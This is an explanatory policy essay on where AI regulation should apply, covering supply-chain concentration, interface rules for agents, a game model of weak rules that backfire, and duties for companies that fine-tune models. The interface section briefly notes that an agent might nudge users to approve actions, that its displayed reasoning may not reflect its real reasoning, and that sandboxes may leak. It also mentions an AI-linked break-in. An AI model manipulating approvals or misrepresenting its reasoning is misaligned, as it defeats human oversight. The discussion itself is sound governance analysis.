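The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with 36 major model developers and searched the web for each one's deals and partnerships, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model then read more than 13,000 documents and recorded who supplied, funded, owned or worked with whom. After filtering, the map contains 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The researchers checked 50 of the language model's records by hand. They confirmed 45 in full, found one with the wrong status, and could not verify the other four.

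Concentration among companies was measured by squaring each company's share of the links and adding up the squares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of companies with equal shares that would produce the same concentration.

| Part of the network | Companies | Share of links held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
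| Chips and computing | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 72.8% | 83.1 |

Chips and computing are the most concentrated on both measures, which supports the argument for acting there. Data is less concentrated, so a government would have to deal with more suppliers to control it.

However, these figures count reported relationships, not sales. Large developers attract more press coverage, and the searches began with them. A company can also be indispensable without having many links. ASML, the only supplier of EUV machines, is not among the ten companies with the most links between different groups in the hardware network.

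Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but their evidence is mixed. The top tenth of companies has a growing share of links, and a standard measure of inequality has also risen. But the equivalent number of equal companies has grown too, which by their definition means less concentration. All three measures can rise together when many small companies join the network, because the top tenth then includes more companies even if no single company gains share.

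The map also shows a problem with asking one company to watch another. Microsoft and OpenAI had an investment link in all 48 months and a supply link in 39 of them. If the law required cloud providers to report on their customers' training runs, Microsoft would have to report on a company it partly owns.

Concentration also makes companies more powerful. Curl and Rozenshtein note that a regulator can watch five companies more easily than five hundred, but that five very large companies can lobby more effectively to weaken the rules. If new companies can enter the market easily, strict rules on the established ones may push customers towards less careful suppliers.

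### What makes a good point of intervention

A good point of intervention is measurable, controllable and relevant to the risk. Outsiders can find out what is happening there with reasonable accuracy, someone can change or stop it, and changing it would reduce the harm.

A weakness on one criterion can cancel out strengths on the others. An official could measure a data centre's electricity use precisely and have the power cut off, but the meter wouldn't show whether the chips were training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather. A user's intentions are highly relevant to misuse but very hard to measure before the user acts.

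Relevance can also change while the other two stay the same. Officials can count chips as easily as they could in 2022, but better algorithms have made compute a weaker guide to capability.

Even a rule that applies at a well-chosen point needs an agency with the authority, staff and budget to enforce it. Curl and Rozenshtein add that the chance of getting caught deters people far more than the size of the penalty. A 2% chance of a $50 million fine and a 50% chance of a $2 million fine both have an expected cost of $1 million, but on this view the second deters more. The supporting research is about crime, so it may apply less well to companies whose lawyers calculate expected costs, but it is still a good reason to fund inspectors before raising the maximum fine.

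### Bluntness and the cheapest way to prevent harm

Curl and Rozenshtein's main argument against acting early is that earlier measures tend to be blunter. A chip supplier doesn't know what a customer's model will do, and a model developer can't foresee every use. The same detailed knowledge of virology could help someone make a weapon or a vaccine. A company that offers the model to hospitals knows much more about its users and can restrict one use without affecting others.

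The principle works best for harms that depend on context. Whether a fake speech by a politician is satire or deception depends on how people share it and who sees it. A sexual image of a child is harmful in any context, so there is much less reason to wait to see how someone uses a model made to produce such images.

Acting later doesn't guarantee precision, though, because precision also depends on how a rule identifies its target. The payment companies' pressure on Civitai came long after release and was still imprecise, while data filtering can be precise even though it happens before training.

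A related principle from accident law places responsibility on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a patient follows false medical advice from a chatbot. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company offering the chatbot could have added warnings, a platform that spread the advice could have labelled it, and the patient could have asked a doctor. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest starting with developers and deployers when a system fails unpredictably, and with users when they deliberately misuse it.

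Harm is sometimes cheapest to prevent upstream, because a developer can fix a fault once for all its customers, whereas 10,000 customers would each have to find and correct it. But placing responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply works only if the law can reach them. If a user is deliberately hiding abroad, a more expensive measure aimed at a supplier may be the only one that works.

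### Is safety a property of a model?

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the stronger claim that whether an output is dangerous usually depends on context the model doesn't have. A phishing email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with the malicious part on the web page it links to. A model that refused to write any such message would also refuse a lot of legitimate office email. They therefore think that most defences against misuse, such as software that scans email for dangerous links, should be outside the model.

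OpenAI's later experiment partly supports them, because ChatGPT's surrounding software and instructions made a model much less likely to hack computers. But in the Hugging Face break-in, the dangerous context was inside the developer, before release. If safety depends on context, regulators have a reason to look at how a company tests and uses its models, which may mean acting well before deployment.

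Some differences between models also matter in most contexts. A model that never learned how to make a virus more contagious is less dangerous than one that did, unless someone supplies the information. And once a developer publishes the weights, nobody controls all the contexts in which people run them.

In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) think AI laws rely too much on computing power, though they would keep compute thresholds as a trigger for closer scrutiny. They compare AI models to vehicles. An experienced driver taking a large pickup truck through a city at 10 miles an hour is less dangerous than a teenager driving a small Fiat at 90. Likewise, a small model in a hospital could do more harm than a large one confined to a laboratory. Frazier and Reddie wrongly describe the EU's "high-risk" label as based largely on compute. The label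 depends mostly on use, such as hiring, and compute matters for the separate category of systemic risk.

Their own remedy applies partly before deployment. Developers would disclose what their training data covers, where it came from and how old it is, so that experts could rate how well a model suits different uses. A model trained on records from North American hospitals might work badly in a rural African clinic, and fine-tuning might not fully fix this. Experts can therefore need information about decisions the developer made months earlier to rate a model.

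### Mueller's objection to governing "AI" at all

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, rejects "AI" as a category for regulation. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he describes what people call AI as an ecosystem of computing devices, networks, data and software. His argument has five steps.

1. AI is an outgrowth of computing, not a new technology. Researchers already saw its potential in the 1940s, and it advanced as all four parts of the ecosystem improved.
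2. The problems people attribute to AI appeared earlier, with the internet and other forms of computing.
3. No clear line therefore separates governing AI from governing computing.
4. Controlling what AI can do requires control of devices, networks, data and software together.
5. Such control would restrict free expression, competition and innovation. It would also concentrate power, and no single state has authority over the whole ecosystem.

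In a later version of the paper, Mueller maps five recent proposals for governing AI to the four parts. He concludes that any real attempt to control AI capabilities requires systemic control of all four, so "governing AI" means "total control of distributed computing". He would regulate specific applications instead.

The conclusion is much less convincing for narrow measures. The table applies his four parts to five measures that governments and companies have adopted.

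| Measure | Devices | Networks | Data | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licences for advanced chips and their rental | Yes | Remote use | No | No |
| Blocking crawlers | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Removing weapons-related text before training | No | No | Yes | No |
| EU duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute used as a trigger | No | No | Yes |
| UK offence covering tools made to create child abuse images | No | No | No | Yes |

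None of the measures controls data, computing power, networks and unreleased models all at once, but each can be useful without stopping everyone. Blocking most unwanted crawlers helps a newspaper even if some get through, and a chip control can raise a rival's costs without making training impossible.

Mueller's argument is stronger against attempts to close every gap. American controls have already spread from chip exports to chip rentals, and security agencies now want closer monitoring of AI companies' customers. A government determined to keep a capability from everyone it distrusts could end up supervising a large part of computing. Whether it should do so depends on how dangerous the capability is, which his four-part model doesn't measure.

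His alternative also works only when there is an application to regulate. A rule for a particular product would not have covered the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

### Regulating what the user sees

Rules could also apply to user interfaces instead of models. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied 22 publicly available agents and identified six features that a law could require. One involves a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep an agent away from the rest of a computer.

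| Feature | What the user could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning and actions | Follow the agent's plan step by step | The displayed reasoning may not match how the model reached its decision |
| Transfer of control | Pause the agent or take over | Half-finished actions may be hard to reverse |
| Watch mode | Supervise the agent on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, while it collects less information | People stop paying attention |
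| Custom rules | Decide which actions need approval | Rules can be ambiguous, and an agent might nudge the user to approve |
| Editable memory | Read, correct or delete what the agent has stored | Developers can bury the option in a menu |
| Sandbox status | See whether the agent is isolated and whether the isolation still works | A poor measure could make a leaking sandbox look safe |

Interface rules have precedents. Several countries require marketing emails to include an easy way to unsubscribe, and accessibility laws make companies design for people with disabilities. An interface rule can also force changes earlier in development. For example, to offer a working stop button, a developer has to build an agent that can halt safely in the middle of a task.

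Feng and colleagues would start with features that companies have little commercial reason to provide. Many developers already display an agent's reasoning because customers find it useful, but few report whether its sandbox is working properly. Feng and colleagues also want outside evaluators to check that the features work, and policymakers to test how the features affect users before relying on them.

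Their study shows that many of these features are practical, but it did not measure whether they prevent harm. An interface also helps only if the person watching it responds well. OpenAI's staff, for example, let their security test continue despite an early alert. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also run it without the required interface.

### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

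If a government regulates only the company that sells the finished product, that company's supplier may do less about safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this could happen, using a game between an upstream company that builds a general model and a downstream company that adapts it for a particular use.

1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies.
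2. The companies agree how to divide the revenue. The upstream company gets a share δ.
3. The upstream company raises safety from zero to *x*.
4. The downstream company raises it further, to *y*.
5. The companies sell the product and divide the revenue. If either has refused to take part, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The profits are

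upstream: δ*y* − *x*²

downstream: (1 − δ)*y* − (*y* − *x*)²

If the companies split the revenue equally and no rule applies, each gains 0.5 for every unit of safety it adds, while the cost of adding more keeps rising. Each stops at 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.50 and each company earns 0.125 + 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the downstream company to reach 0.40, which is less than the companies already achieve. Without the rule, if the upstream company added nothing, its partner would add only 0.25, and the upstream company would earn 0.125. With the rule, its partner must reach 0.40 regardless, so the upstream company can spend nothing on safety and still earn half of 0.40, or 0.20. That is more than the 0.1875 it earns by investing, so it stops investing, and the product ends up less safe than with no rule.

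| Minimum safety level | Added upstream | Added downstream | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40, downstream only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60, downstream only | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 upstream and 1.00 for the product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the companies split revenue equally, the rule reduces safety if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.50. Below 0.375, half the revenue from a product that barely complies is too little to make the upstream company stop investing. Above 0.50, the rule requires more safety than the companies would have provided without it. A stricter downstream rule can therefore increase safety, but in this example the upstream company contributes just enough to keep its partner in the deal, and the partner earns nothing.

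Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever each company gets a share of the revenue, some weak rule will backfire in this game. They found the same effect when they simulated 49,686 games in which the companies could also invest in performance.

Suitable rules for both companies double the product's safety and leave both better off. The companies couldn't reliably achieve this by themselves, because once the upstream company had added 0.50 to the product's safety, the downstream company could choose to add only 0.25. It would then earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25 and leave the upstream company with 0.125. A legal minimum prevents this, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

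The game assumes that customers notice safety and pay for it. It largely leaves out harm to third parties, such as people who catch a disease that someone made with a model's help. The result also depends on other assumptions. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analysed one model provider that serves several competing companies, and found that minimum safety rules did not backfire in this way. They increased investment whether they applied to the provider or to the companies, although strict rules reduced profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

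Tsoy's provider invests before it negotiates its fees, so customers can pay more for a safer model. In the game by Laufer and colleagues, the companies fix their shares before investing. Tsoy also assumes a different relationship between spending and safety, and covers only less serious errors, such as bad advice or offensive text. Neither paper tests its predictions on real companies, so the possibility that rules on use will backfire is something for lawmakers to check, not a general objection to such rules. In both papers, an upstream company may invest too little because others get part of the benefit, which is a reason to place at least some duties upstream.

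### Duties for companies that modify models

Duties on a model's original developer can fail if someone else changes the model afterwards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines companies and individuals that fine-tune someone else's model or connect it to new tools. These developers can make a model more capable or remove its safeguards, sometimes by accident. They may not know enough about the original model to recognise the danger, and the original developer can't predict every change.

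Governments could require developers who modify a model to test it for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. But there are many such developers, from individuals to large corporations, so one set of duties wouldn't suit them all. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to summarise notes shouldn't need the same tests as a company that trains one to attack software.

A government could instead require the original developer to add safeguards and limit what others may change. This would involve fewer companies, but developers might forbid useful modifications, and the regulator could not act directly against someone who got around the limits. A lighter approach would be to publish voluntary guidance and clarify who is liable when a modified model causes harm.

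Williams and colleagues recommend that governments start with guidance and include the risk of later modifications in any rules for original developers. Governments should add direct duties for downstream developers only where those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Those duties would need a better trigger than the EU's one-third rule for compute. A trigger based on what the modified model can do would be more relevant, but someone would first have to test the model.

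Direct duties matter most for open-weight models, but they are also hardest to enforce there, because a regulator may never find out about a person who modifies a model at home.
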